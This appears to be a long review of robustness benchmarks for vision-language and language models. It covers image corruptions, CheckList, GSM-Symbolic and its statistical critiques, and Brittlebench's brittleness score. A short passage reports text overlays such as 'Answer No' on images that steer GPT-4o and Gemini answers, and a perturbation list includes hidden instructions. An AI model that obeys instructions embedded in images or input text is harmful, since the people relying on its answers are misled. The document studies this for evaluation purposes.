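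Saxena and colleagues count how often a milder level lowers accuracy more than the next stronger one. These reversals occurred in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. They attribute the reversals to real model behaviour because the images and answers don't vary between runs. But a different sample of questions could still have given a different order, and a difference of one question is enough to count as a reversal. If a transformation had no effect at any level, chance alone would produce a reversal five times out of six. Most drops on MMMU-Pro are close to zero, so most of its reversals are probably due to chance.

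### Transformations that change the right answer

Some changes to an image can change the correct answer to a question about it. If the question is whether the cup is to the left of the plate, mirroring the image changes the answer from "yes" to "no". A model that correctly answers "no" will be marked wrong if the benchmark keeps "yes" as the correct answer. Inverting the colours turns a white dog black. Removing colour makes a question about colour unanswerable, and a text overlay can add words to an image when the question is about the words in it.

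Saxena and colleagues compute all their scores on the same questions and don't mention removing those whose correct answer changes when the image is altered. This affects some of their most striking results. Turning the image upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, inverting its colours by 10.1 and mirroring it by 6.9, and they describe these drops as large failures under trivial changes. If mirroring changed the right answer to 5% of the questions, a model that read every image correctly would lose 5 points. Nobody has published the real share, so it isn't clear how much of the loss comes from model errors.

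The problem may extend to the graded transformations. Among MMBench categories, image style has the largest average loss, at 5.3 points. A strong distortion could well change the right answer to a question about whether a picture is a photograph or a painting.

In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) separated the two effects by using a language model to sort questions into two groups. In the first, the answer depends on the image's orientation, such as which way a turtle is facing. In the second, it doesn't, such as whether a man is wearing a grey suit. They then rotated the images in steps of 30 degrees. Answers changed more often in the first group, as they should, but a considerable number also changed in the second, and only those changes are clear evidence of a weakness.

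Their questions come from NaturalBench, which pairs every question with two images that call for different answers. A model that ignores the images can't get both right, so this design deals with blind guessing before the test, while visual gain only measures it afterwards.

For mirrored images, test designers could also keep the affected questions and swap "left" and "right" in the expected answers. The expected output would then be covariant, like the regions in the 2005 benchmark, and the test would measure whether the model's answers change to match the mirrored image.

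### Sampling error and the worst of 133 settings

For a model with 88% accuracy on 869 MMBench questions, the standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 869), or about 1.1 points. On MMMU-Pro, an accuracy of 35% has a standard error of about 2.1 points with 532 questions and 2.6 with 324.

Drops are more precise than one would expect from these numbers because the questions stay the same. Under mild glass blur, Qwen3-VL-8B went from right to wrong on 10.6% of the MMBench questions and lost 8.2 points overall, so it must have gone from wrong to right on about 2.4%. The paired standard error is 1.2 points, and the 95% interval for the drop runs from roughly 6 to 10.5 points, so the harm from glass blur is real. Averaging over nine models doesn't shrink the error to a third, because all nine answered the same questions.

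Reporting the worst of 133 settings tends to exaggerate the drop, because the largest of many noisy measurements is usually too large. If no transformation really affected a model's accuracy on MMMU-Pro, but each one switched about 7% of its answers from right to wrong or wrong to right (close to the average at high severity), each measured drop would have a standard error of 1.5 points with 324 questions. The largest of 133 independent values lies on average about 2.6 standard errors above the mean, so the model would still show a "worst drop" of almost 4 points. The real settings aren't independent, so the bias is probably somewhat smaller. Even so, the worst drop of 5.6 points for both Molmo2 models on MMMU-Pro is much weaker evidence of a real effect than it looks. The bias hardly matters on MMBench, because the worst drops are far larger and every model has the same worst setting.

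An average avoids this bias but can hide a serious failure. *CLEAR* (2026) introduces a benchmark with 16 corruptions at three levels and reports the average over all 16 at each level. If one corruption lowered the score by 30 points and the other 15 had no effect, the average drop would be under 2 points. It makes sense to report both the average and the individual results, with error bars.

Small samples remain common in this field. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) blurred 100 images that a model with 7 billion parameters and one with 500 million had both handled correctly. Each model then got three images wrong, a loss of 3 points, which is consistent with a true loss of anywhere between about 1 and 8 points. Because both models had handled all the original images correctly, blur could lower their scores but not raise them.

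### Model size and written reasoning

On MMBench, a model's robustness depended more on its family than on its size. Saxena and colleagues measured the share of settings in which a model lost more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. This share was 3.8% for the Qwen models with 4 and 30 billion parameters and 5.3% for the one with 8 billion. For the InternVL models, it was between 8.3% and 9.8%, again without a clear order by size.

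Two or three model sizes per family are too few to rule out a modest benefit from size. The largest Qwen model also complicates the comparison, because it uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time.

The benchmark also reports an mCE on MMBench, using Gemma 3 instead of AlexNet as the baseline. This score adds almost no information beyond clean accuracy, because most corruption settings barely change the models' error rates. The largest Qwen model gets 9.3% of the clean questions wrong, which is 63% of Gemma 3's 14.7%, and its mCE is 62.9. The largest InternVL model's clean error rate is 91% of Gemma 3's, and its mCE is 92.0.

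Writing out the reasoning first raised clean accuracy on MMMU-Pro but made the worst losses bigger. The version of Qwen3-VL-8B that reasons before answering scored 50.0% on clean images, almost 15 points above the version that answers directly. Under the strongest enlargement, the reasoning version fell 23.1 points to 26.9%, while the direct version fell 8.9 points to 26.3%. The extra reasoning seems to have helped mainly when the image was readable. This also means MMMU-Pro depends more on its images than the direct models' small visual gain suggests.

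### Proprietary models, real photographs and the form of the question

VLM-RobustBench doesn't test proprietary models. In a separate study, Rosenfeld and colleagues tested two, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 560 images with very slight changes. Shifting an image sideways by up to 16 pixels changed about 8% of GPT-4o's answers and 7% of Gemini's. At least one of the shifts changed the answer for 19% of the images with GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini. As in ImageNet-P, a changed answer isn't always a new error. Both models are now old, but their rates were close to those of the small open models in the same study.

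The one large difference came from text placed on the image, such as "Answer 'No'". At least one such overlay changed GPT-4o's answer on 92% of the images, compared with 41% for Gemini. These overlays are instructions, so a model that follows them may still have processed the image correctly. Average accuracy can also hide their effect. In one comparison, "Answer 'No'" lowered accuracy from 73% to 52% on questions where the right answer was "yes" and raised it from 81% to 92% where it was "no".

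*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) includes newer proprietary models and compares the accuracy losses that models predict for themselves with their actual losses under blur, compression, noise and covered areas. The tasks depend on fine detail, such as reading text and charts. Most of the 25 models overestimated the harm from blur, often predicting an accuracy of zero when accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only to the level of guessing. For nearly every model, the average loss of the other models was a better forecast than its own. The predictions of GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were only 2 and 3 points further off than that average, compared with 15 for the open models. The same image changes therefore seem to affect models in similar ways, which agrees with the shared worst settings in VLM-RobustBench. But blur that leaves a model guessing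 is far more harmful than any blur in that benchmark, so the results depend heavily on the task and the strength of the change.

The order of difficulty among image faults is different again in real photographs. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) tested how well four models describe products in photographs with real faults. For GPT, blur lowered the odds of a good description by 93.8% and rotation by 86.8%. If GPT described 90% of faultless photographs well, it would describe about 36% of blurred photographs and 54% of rotated ones well. Molmo had more trouble with rotation than with blur. Models may need to read the label to identify a product, which would explain why blur does so much harm.

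The form of the question can also make a loss look smaller or larger, even with the same model and images. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) tested models with questions and with a simple classifier trained on their image features. Under strong blur, InternVL3's accuracy on bird species fell by 29 points with the classifier but by only 6 on multiple-choice questions. Qwen2.5-VL showed the opposite pattern on aircraft, losing 7 points with the classifier, 14 on multiple-choice questions and 28 on true-or-false questions.

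### Damaged images with misspelled questions

VLM-RobustBench changes only the image, but users can send a blurred photograph and a mistyped question together. *M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) changes both the image and the text. It applies five kinds of image corruption and five kinds of text perturbation, such as typing errors and stray spaces, to 1,500 questions, at four strengths each. Every question therefore has 20 versions with only the image changed, 20 with only the text changed, and 20 × 20 = 400 with both changed.

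The benchmark has more safeguards than most against changing the right answer. Its software never edits numbers, negations, question words or words of fewer than four letters, and it does not rotate or mirror images or add overlays to them. Two people checked 300 of the altered questions and found that all had kept their meaning.

The average effect was small. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 71.5% on the originals to 69.4% with one change and 67.3% with two. Wan and Wang then looked only at the 540 questions that this model answered correctly in the original and in all 40 versions with one change. On these questions, it failed 0.5% of the tests that combined two changes, but 28.7% of the questions had at least one failure. For Qwen3-VL, the corresponding share of questions was 25.8%.

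These two percentages are worst-case figures for the 400 combinations, not the chance that a user will get a wrong answer. The failures are concentrated in a minority of questions, each of which fails about seven combinations on average. If the failures had been spread at random over all the combined tests, about 87% of the questions would have had at least one.

To check that the failures weren't accidents, Wan and Wang reran the failed tests. About 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of comparable tests that had passed failed when rerun. They also reviewed 71 failures by hand and judged 57 clearly valid. The others were disputable because of issues such as synonyms or doubtful reference answers, so the true share of fragile questions is probably a little lower than reported.

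Testing only the strongest changes would have missed many of these failures. Of the questions that also passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 14.1% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.4% for Qwen3-VL failed a milder combination. With text, this can happen because the software chooses which words to misspell anew at each strength, so a mild version can damage an important word that the strongest version leaves intact. In one case, slight blur and a few confused letters each left the answer "black" unchanged, but together they changed it to "brown".

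## CheckList and GSM-Symbolic: text variants whose right answer is known

When a camera moves around a flat wall, a homography gives the new position of every point on it. Sentences have no such geometry, so the designers of text benchmarks need another way to know the right answer after a change. CheckList relies mainly on edits whose effect on the answer any speaker of the language knows, such as swapping one city for another in a complaint about an airline. GSM-Symbolic relies mainly on school arithmetic problems, whose answers a formula can recompute after each change.

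### CheckList's three kinds of test

Before CheckList, language researchers mostly judged a model by its accuracy on examples held back from the training data. These examples share the training data's biases, and a single score doesn't show where a model fails. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) proposed CheckList as a remedy in *Beyond Accuracy* (not the error consistency paper with the same main title). They borrowed the idea from software engineers, who test a program's behaviours one at a time without looking at its code. CheckList is a grid whose rows are language skills, such as vocabulary or negation, and whose columns are three kinds of test. Testers fill the cells with sentences, many generated from templates.

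Their main example is sentiment analysis, which labels a text as positive, negative or neutral. They used tweets to airlines.

- In an invariance test, the output must stay the same. The software might replace "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet that asks an airline to fly there.
- In a directional test, the output must move in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. The software adds "You are lame." to a tweet, and the model fails if its sentiment score rises by more than 0.1.
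- A minimum functionality test uses short new sentences with known labels. "The food is not poor", for example, should come out as positive or neutral.

The directional test is a loose form of covariance, because the tester knows which way the score should move but not how far. In some directional tests, though, the tester knows the exact new label. For example, two questions that both ask for the population of England are duplicates, and changing "England" to "Turkey" in one of them makes them non-duplicates. Minimum functionality tests are small labelled test sets, since there is no original item to compare with.

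In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues ran the tests on three commercial services and on research models including RoBERTa. The table shows the percentage of test cases each system failed.

| Test | Kind | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap place names | Invariance | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 6.4 |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | Invariance | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 3.8 |
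| Add a negative phrase | Directional | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 13.2 |
| Opinion that has changed over time | Minimum functionality | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 11.0 |
| Negated neutral statement | Minimum functionality | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 95.4 |
| Negation at the end | Minimum functionality | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 7.2 |

A typical sentence for the last row is "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Microsoft's and Amazon's services got every such sentence wrong. This is a clear fault, but it doesn't show how often the services misjudged real tweets, because nobody counted how many tweets have this form. RoBERTa's 95.4% needs even more caution, because the model may have failed mostly because it had no neutral examples to train on. The researchers trained it only on positive and negative examples and counted an answer as neutral if the model gave "positive" a probability between one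 third and two thirds.

These figures are now of historical interest, but the method was useful in a user study. People who tested a model with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

### School problems as formulas

GSM8K is a popular collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems. By 2024 the best models solved about 95% of its test questions, and some models may have seen them in training. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) therefore turned 100 of the test questions into templates. Each template replaces the names and numbers with variables, sets a range for each number, adds conditions (for example, that the answer must be a whole number) and includes the solution as a formula. The team generated 50 versions of each question, which gave 50 test sets of 100 questions.

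One template is about toys. The question gives the total number of toys n and the numbers of building blocks x, stuffed animals y and stacking rings z. The remaining toys are bouncy balls, and the model has to work out how many there are:

answer = n − x − y − z

The table shows the original values and two invented instances that fit the template's ranges.

| | Total n | Blocks x | Animals y | Rings z | Answer |
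|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62 | 31 | 8 | 9 | 14 |
| Instance 1 | 240 | 55 | 32 | 48 | 105 |
| Instance 2 | 310 | 70 | 45 | 60 | 135 |

An instance can also give the child in the story a new name, which has no effect on the answer.

This is the closest text equivalent of the covariant test of 2005. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule as P(f(x)) = g(P(x)), where P is the model, f changes the input and g specifies how the output should change. For the region detectors, g was the homography; here, it replaces the old answer with the formula's new result. A model that has only memorised "14" would pass any test in which the answer stays the same, but it fails both instances in the table.

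The 2005 image benchmark made each view harder on purpose and measured how quickly the detectors got worse. In GSM-Symbolic, by contrast, a drop in score suggests that a model relied on memory only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones. But new numbers can also lower scores by making the arithmetic harder. For people and many language models, 310 − 70 − 45 − 60 is harder to work out than 62 − 31 − 8 − 9.

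### What the 2024 tests found

The team tested 25 models. Each model first saw eight solved problems and then had to reason step by step. These are some of the accuracies in per cent:

| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
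| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Twenty-two of the 25 models scored lower on average on problems with new names and numbers than on the originals. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models try to reproduce solution steps from their training data rather than reason formally.

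The added clauses make a question longer and harder. In one example, a call costs $0.60 per minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 per minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs 6 + 25 = $31. Another clause lowers the price to $0.30 per minute after the first 25 minutes, and the answer becomes 6 + 7.50 + 10.50 = $24. A further clause gives a 25% discount on bills above $10, which lowers the answer to $18. Accuracy fell steeply for the small models but hardly at all for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Each clause adds calculations as well as reasoning, so we can't tell from the decline which of them causes the errors.

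### How much of the drop is real

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) objected to the statistical analysis in the GSM-Symbolic paper. Mirzadeh and colleagues had thought it noteworthy that Gemma2-9b's scores on its best and worst test sets differed by more than 12 points, but scores on sets of 100 questions always vary by chance. If the model had a 79.1% chance of solving each question independently, the standard deviation between sets would be √(0.791 × 0.209 / 100), or 4.1 points. The reported standard deviation is only 3.0 points, probably because some templates are easy in every version and others are always hard.

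The drop is the difference between the score on only 100 original questions and the average score on 5,000 new ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as an exact number and tested whether the average of the 50 new sets differed from it, which makes a significant result far too likely. If one of the 50 generated sets were picked at random and labelled "the original", it would differ significantly from the other 49 by this test more than three times in four, even though it was generated in the same way.

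Ivanova and colleagues used a test that allows for chance in both the original and the new scores. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new questions, and one did significantly better. Two of these four results probably come from mistakes in the published scores, where someone seems to have copied one model version's row to another. The base version of Llama3-8b has exactly the same average and standard deviation on the new questions (74.6 and 2.94) as the instruction-tuned version, although the two scored 61% and 74% on the originals. The two versions of Gemma-7b show the same pattern.

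Their test ignored the pairing between each original and its 50 variants, which makes it less sensitive than it could be. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open models again and used the pairing. They fitted this model to each one's answers:

logit(probability of a right answer) = a + b · v + u

Here v is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant, u is the difficulty of the template, and b is the effect of changing the names and numbers. The effect was significant for eight of the 20 models, while chance alone would produce about one significant result. The base version of Gemma-7b, one of the models with doubtful published scores, was not among the eight. So it seems that some older models did react to the changes, but far fewer than the original paper implied.

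Larger numbers explain part of the effect. The toy template allows totals from 100 to 500, so it can't generate the original question, whose total is 62. Długosz and colleagues found a clear shift towards larger numbers across all questions. They measured each question's "load" by adding the base-10 logarithms of its numbers, which gives 5.1 for the original toy question and 7.3 for Instance 1. When they included this load in the statistical model, the effect of the variants was no longer significant for four of the eight. The effect may still exist in those four, since 100 originals are too few to detect a small one.

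Arithmetic errors probably can't explain the whole drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote down and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new questions. With three or four calculations per question, this difference would lower the model's accuracy by about 2 points, but accuracy fell by 8. Both groups of critics also argue that an arithmetic error isn't a failure of reasoning, but the two are hard to separate. In GSM-Ranges, a 2025 study that Długosz and colleagues cite, larger numbers often made the solution steps themselves worse.

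In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions. They hold that anyone who truly understands a problem will solve it again when only the names change, so even small inconsistencies matter. In their data, Gemma2-9b sometimes fails a renamed question after solving the original. Their point about consistency is fair, but counting the answers that change between right and wrong would measure consistency better than the average drop in accuracy does.

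### One irrelevant sentence

Accuracy fell most on GSM-NoOp, which adds a sentence that shouldn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that the drop was significant for all 25 models. Most of the models tested did no better when given eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra sentence.

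The size of the loss is clear, but its meaning depends on whether the added sentences are really irrelevant. Another problem gives the prices of bread and muffins and asks how much more the bread costs, "if we plan to donate" some of each. Mirzadeh and colleagues expect models to ignore the donation, but a careful reader could think it was there for a purpose.

In March 2026, the LessWrong forum post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tested this with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, so Opus 4.6 wrote new sentences meant to be irrelevant to GSM-Symbolic problems. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 usable sentences (12%) to be truly irrelevant. In one that passed, some of the boys in a problem were siblings of some of the girls. In one that failed, three of a player's baskets turned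 out to be worth two points instead of three, which plausibly changes the total.

On all 945 questions, the models lost about as much accuracy as those in the original study. On the 117 approved questions, they lost 0 to 2 points, which is at most two or three questions and could be chance. GPT-4o had lost 32 points in 2024. A true loss of a few points would be hard to detect with 117 questions, but a loss of 30 would be obvious.

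This is good evidence that ambiguous questions caused much of the loss for strong models. The loss was close to zero with either judge's selection, but the two judges often disagreed, since Opus, the second judge, kept 36% of the sentences. A language model may also tend to call a sentence ambiguous when the sentence would mislead the model itself. If so, the filter would remove some questions on which models make real mistakes. People would have to check the sentences, preferably including the originals, to settle this.

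The results are also weak evidence about the small models of 2024, which may have failed for other reasons. School arithmetic of this kind is probably too easy to reveal much about the limits of the newer models' reasoning.

### Why a small edit can change the question

A slightly blurred photograph of an otter still shows an otter, but changing a single letter in a text can change its meaning. Racharak and colleagues test robustness to typing errors by changing "I'm so tired" to "I'm so tried". Because "tried" is a real word, a reader has to guess that it's a mistake.

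Their negation test has a more serious problem. The answer is supposed to reverse when "Would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" becomes "would it be not uncommon to find a penguin in Miami?" But "not uncommon" means roughly "common", so the right answer to both questions is "no", and a model that understood them would fail the test. Another of their edits changes the question to one about finding a penguin in Miami "quickly", which is hard to interpret.

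Deleting words is risky for the same reason. Without "not", the question "Which of these is not a metal?" has the opposite answer. Synonyms also seldom mean the same thing in every context. "Cheap" and "inexpensive" can describe the same hotel price, but in a review "cheap" can also be a complaint. A test designer therefore has to know both the edit and the task. Changing "cheap" to "inexpensive" is harmless if the question is about the price, but it could change the right answer if the question is about the reviewer's opinion.

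CheckList's published examples give "negative" as the expected label for "Do I think that airline was exceptional? Yes." This is probably a misprint, but the same mistake in even a simple template would mislabel every sentence made from it.

### Checking that the answer has stayed the same

Templates let designers do much of the checking before they test any model. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a program to verify that the original numbers met each template's conditions and led to the original answer. They then read ten random instances of each template. After the tests, they reviewed every question that fewer than two models had solved. This last check takes little work and can find broken questions, but it misses those whose recorded answer is wrong if several models happen to give the same answer.

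Free edits can change a text's meaning, and people are the most reliable judges of whether they have. Human checkers found no altered meanings in M³-Test, probably because its software avoids risky edits, but more than a third of the failures that Terragni's group checked were false alarms. Human checking is also slow, and a benchmark with many edits can easily produce hundreds of thousands of questions.

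Many designers therefore use a language model as the judge. Tran (2026) did this in *perturber* for an open-source software library from IBM. The library contains 68 text perturbations in 11 families, from typing errors and extra spaces to full paraphrases. Most give identical output for the same text, settings and random seed, so different researchers can test the same edit. Ten further perturbations reproduce those of Brittlebench, which has its own validity check. The library marks each perturbation as in or out of scope, depending on whether it is a natural change that should preserve the meaning.

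Tran asked Llama-3.3-70B whether each of 313 altered texts still meant the same as its original:

| Group of perturbations | Share judged to have the same meaning |
|---|---|
| Formatting, normalisation and padding | 100% |
| Word-level changes, such as typing errors and synonyms | 74% |
| All in-scope perturbations, on average | 67% |
| Out-of-scope perturbations, such as hidden instructions | 15% |

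The gap between 67% and 15% shows that the judge can tell the two groups apart on average, but it may still be wrong about individual texts. The character family, which includes capital letters and accents, scored low, although people can usually read such text easily. The judge also accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which looks like a different question.

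All 313 pairs also come from six original texts, and Tran describes the results as a demonstration that the method works, not as validated scores for each perturbation. Still, separate rates are more useful than one average for the whole library, because researchers can see from them that doubled spaces need little checking and synonyms need a lot.

A perturbation that passes such a check can still change a model's answers. Tran gives early results on 1,172 multiple-choice science questions. One perturbation, which swaps easily confused words such as "of" and "off", lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.85 points but changed about 50 answers for each model. One model correctly picked wind as the option that is not a form of precipitation, but picked snow when the question began "Which off the following". Tran chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common such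 errors are.

### Text has no natural unit of severity

The severity levels of ImageNet-C are uneven, but each corruption has a physical setting, such as the radius of a blur. For exposure, photographers have a standard unit, the stop. The obvious candidate for measuring changes to text is edit distance, the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives a value from 0 to 1.

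Edit distance measures how different two texts look, which can be almost unrelated to how much their meaning differs. "Which of these is not a metal?" has 30 characters. Deleting "not" and a space reverses the question, but the distance is only 4/30, or 0.13. Writing it all in capitals keeps the meaning but changes 22 characters, a distance of 0.73. In Tran's data, too, edit distance was only weakly related to the judge's verdicts, with a rank correlation of −0.37. Tran uses edit distance to confirm that a text has changed, not to measure how severe the change is.

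The number of edits is a rough measure of severity within one kind of perturbation. Four typing errors in a question are usually worse than one, but a single error in the key word can do more harm than four elsewhere. The count doesn't help to compare different kinds of edit, because nobody can say how many typing errors equal one paraphrase.

The added clauses in GSM-Symbolic come closest to an ordered scale, because the questions get harder from one level to the next. But Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that an extra clause doesn't always add exactly one step of reasoning. Adding clauses also makes the task itself harder, whereas a more severe blur damages the input more but leaves the task the same.

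## Brittlebench and the dispute over prompt sensitivity

A language model may answer a question correctly and then fail on the same question after someone adds typing errors or stray spaces. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity. The prompt is all the text the model receives, including the instructions, the question and any answer options. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found prompt sensitivity in every model it tested, including large commercial ones, and treats it as a weakness of the models. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) had already argued that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers.

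### Fifteen perturbations of existing questions

Brittlebench takes its questions and right answers from eight existing benchmarks. Six of them are multiple-choice: MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions), MathQA, LogiQA (logic) and GPQA (science at graduate level). The other two are GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. There are 15 text perturbations in four groups:

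| Group | Text perturbations |
|---|---|
| Word-level changes | Typing errors, deleted stop words (common words such as "of" and "the"), spaces around punctuation, runs of spaces, merged words, split words |
| Padding | Quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the start and end of the text |
| Added context | A persona, an emotional phrase, an explanatory paraphrase |
| Paraphrases | Different words, a different sentence structure, free rewording |

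The main results use one standard strength for each perturbation. Padding, for example, adds five characters at each end. For typing errors, the program selects each word with a probability of 50%, then alters each character in the selected words with a probability of 50%. This is a high error rate. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), which tests language models as judges of noisy text, cites evidence that roughly a quarter of the words in real text messages depart from standard spelling, and some of those are probably deliberate abbreviations rather than typing errors.

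The same setting can also do more harm to one text than to another. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026), a study of programs that find documents for a search query, notes that one altered word matters more in a short query than in a long one, because a long query contains more overlapping clues. Typing errors probably do more harm to a one-line exam question than to a question with a long passage, even if they affect the same share of words.

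### Whether the questions kept their answers

Romanou and colleagues count a perturbation as harmless if the right answer stays the same and the question still contains the information needed to find it. They checked this for the four riskiest word-level changes: typing errors, deleted stop words, merged words and split words. GPT-5 judged 2,400 altered questions and found that only five (0.2%) had lost crucial information. This could happen when a split broke up a phrase such as "greater than", or when the software deleted an "of" that linked two quantities.

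Three experts judged a smaller sample, and their results cast some doubt on the 99.8%. The experts agreed with one another on 89% of the cases, so at least one of them must have thought the question was damaged in each of the other 11%. GPT-5 agreed with the experts on 94%. If it flagged about 0.2% of this sample as damaged too, nearly all of the remaining 6% must be questions that the experts flagged and GPT-5 accepted. Romanou and colleagues don't report how many questions the experts flagged. The sample may also have included some deliberately damaged items, as their separate check of the paraphrases did.

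A true rate of 6% would lower measured accuracy substantially. If a model got 79% of the original questions right and guessed among four options on the 6% of altered questions that had become unanswerable, its accuracy would fall by 0.06 × (79 − 25) ≈ 3.2 points, even if the other changes did no harm. Claude Opus 4.5, which got 79% of the original questions right, lost 4.3 points to typing errors.

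The 74% rate Tran found for word-level changes is consistent with the 99.8%, because a question can lose some of its meaning and still have the same right answer.

The check doesn't cover the programming tasks, where word-level changes had by far their largest effect, cutting Llama-3.3-70B's HumanEval score from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the damage into their programs, which then no longer ran. For example, they wrote "numbe r" as a variable name, and a stray space that is harmless in English is an error in code. The drop is therefore weak evidence about the models' ability to program, as Romanou and colleagues also conclude.

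### The brittleness score

Some questions are hard for a model however one words them. Romanou and colleagues wanted to separate this difficulty from the effect of the wording, so they split the variance of a model's results into two parts. They record a 1 for each right answer and a 0 for each wrong one. If a share p of a set of results is right, the variance of the set is p(1 − p). It is 0 if all results are the same and at most 0.25, when half are right. Then

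- total variance = variance between the questions' average scores + average variance within a question
- brittleness score = average variance within a question / total variance

The variance within a question is the part that Romanou and colleagues attribute to the prompt. This invented example has four questions under four conditions:

| Question | Original | Spaces | Persona | Typos | Share right | Variance within the question |
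|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

- Total variance: 9 of the 16 results are right, so it is 0.5625 × 0.4375 = 0.246.
- Prompt part: (0 + 0.1875 + 0.25 + 0) / 4 = 0.109.
- Question part: 0.246 − 0.109 = 0.137.
- Brittleness score: 0.109 / 0.246 = 44%.

By this measure, prompts account for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and for more than a quarter in the two commercial ones.

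The score depends on the mix of questions. If the designer drops question 4, which the model always gets wrong, the total variance falls to 0.1875 and the prompt part rises to 0.146. The brittleness score then rises from 44% to 78%, although the model's answers to the remaining questions are the same. A comparison between two benchmarks, or between a strong and a weak model, can therefore reflect the number of very easy and very hard questions as much as any difference in robustness.

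Chance also raises the score. Suppose a model picks one of four options at random each time. With 16 conditions (the original and 15 perturbations), its expected brittleness score is 15/16, or about 94%, because nearly all the variation occurs within questions, even though the wording has no effect on its answers. Romanou and colleagues used one run per prompt, so they couldn't measure how often an answer would have changed without any perturbation. They acknowledge that their prompt part is therefore an upper limit, and that harsher perturbations would raise it.

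This makes one of Brittlebench's findings hard to interpret. More than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA falls within questions, and Brittlebench suggests that many models have already mastered the content of these benchmarks, so they differ mainly in robustness. For GPQA, which is very difficult, guessing seems at least as likely an explanation.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, had proposed a measure that is easier to interpret. For each question, it gives the share of prompt pairs in which the model answers correctly with one prompt and incorrectly with the other. In the example, questions 1 and 4 score 0. Question 2 scores 3/6, because three of the six pairs give different results, and question 3 scores 4/6. The average is 0.29, so two randomly chosen prompts give different results on 29% of the questions. Dropping question 4 raises this to 39%, a much smaller increase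 than in the brittleness score, because the measure doesn't divide by the total variance.

Zhuo and colleagues also found that models' results changed less on questions where the model gave the correct answer a high probability. Prompt sensitivity may therefore partly reflect uncertainty about the answer, since a small change in the prompt can switch a model's answer from B to C if it gives the two nearly equal probability.

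### Losses and changed rankings

The table shows the loss of accuracy under some of the perturbations, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks. A negative number means accuracy rose. The prompts contained no solved examples.

| | Original accuracy (%) | Typos (pp) | Stop words deleted (pp) | Runs of spaces (pp) | Quotation marks as padding (pp) | Persona (pp) | Free paraphrase (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
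| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 8.3 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.1 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5 | 9.3 | 6.2 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | −3.2 |

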